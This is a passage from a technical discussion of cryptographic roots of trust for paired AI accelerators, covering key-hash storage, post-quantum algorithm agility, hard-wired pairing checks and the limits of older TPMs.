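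The permanent memory should store hashes of root keys, not the keys themselves. Each hash takes up 48 bytes, whether the key is 96 bytes long, as with P-384, or 2,592 bytes, as with the largest version of ML-DSA. The chipmaker can therefore add a spare root for a different algorithm using only 48 more bytes.

This arrangement conflicts with one defense against a dishonest chipmaker, which was to build the pairing check into the accelerator's circuits so that no firmware could skip it. A check built into circuits can't switch algorithms. One compromise is for the circuits to verify the authority's approval with LMS and check the pair's secret at every start, while firmware handles everything else. Both checks use hash functions, which the circuits need anyway.

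Hardware already in use has fewer options. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, and that RSA signing is much slower. For US government agencies, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) prioritizes replacing or decommissioning systems that can't support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography. A paired accelerator with only a P-256 root would fall into that group, even if its computing circuits had years of useful life left.
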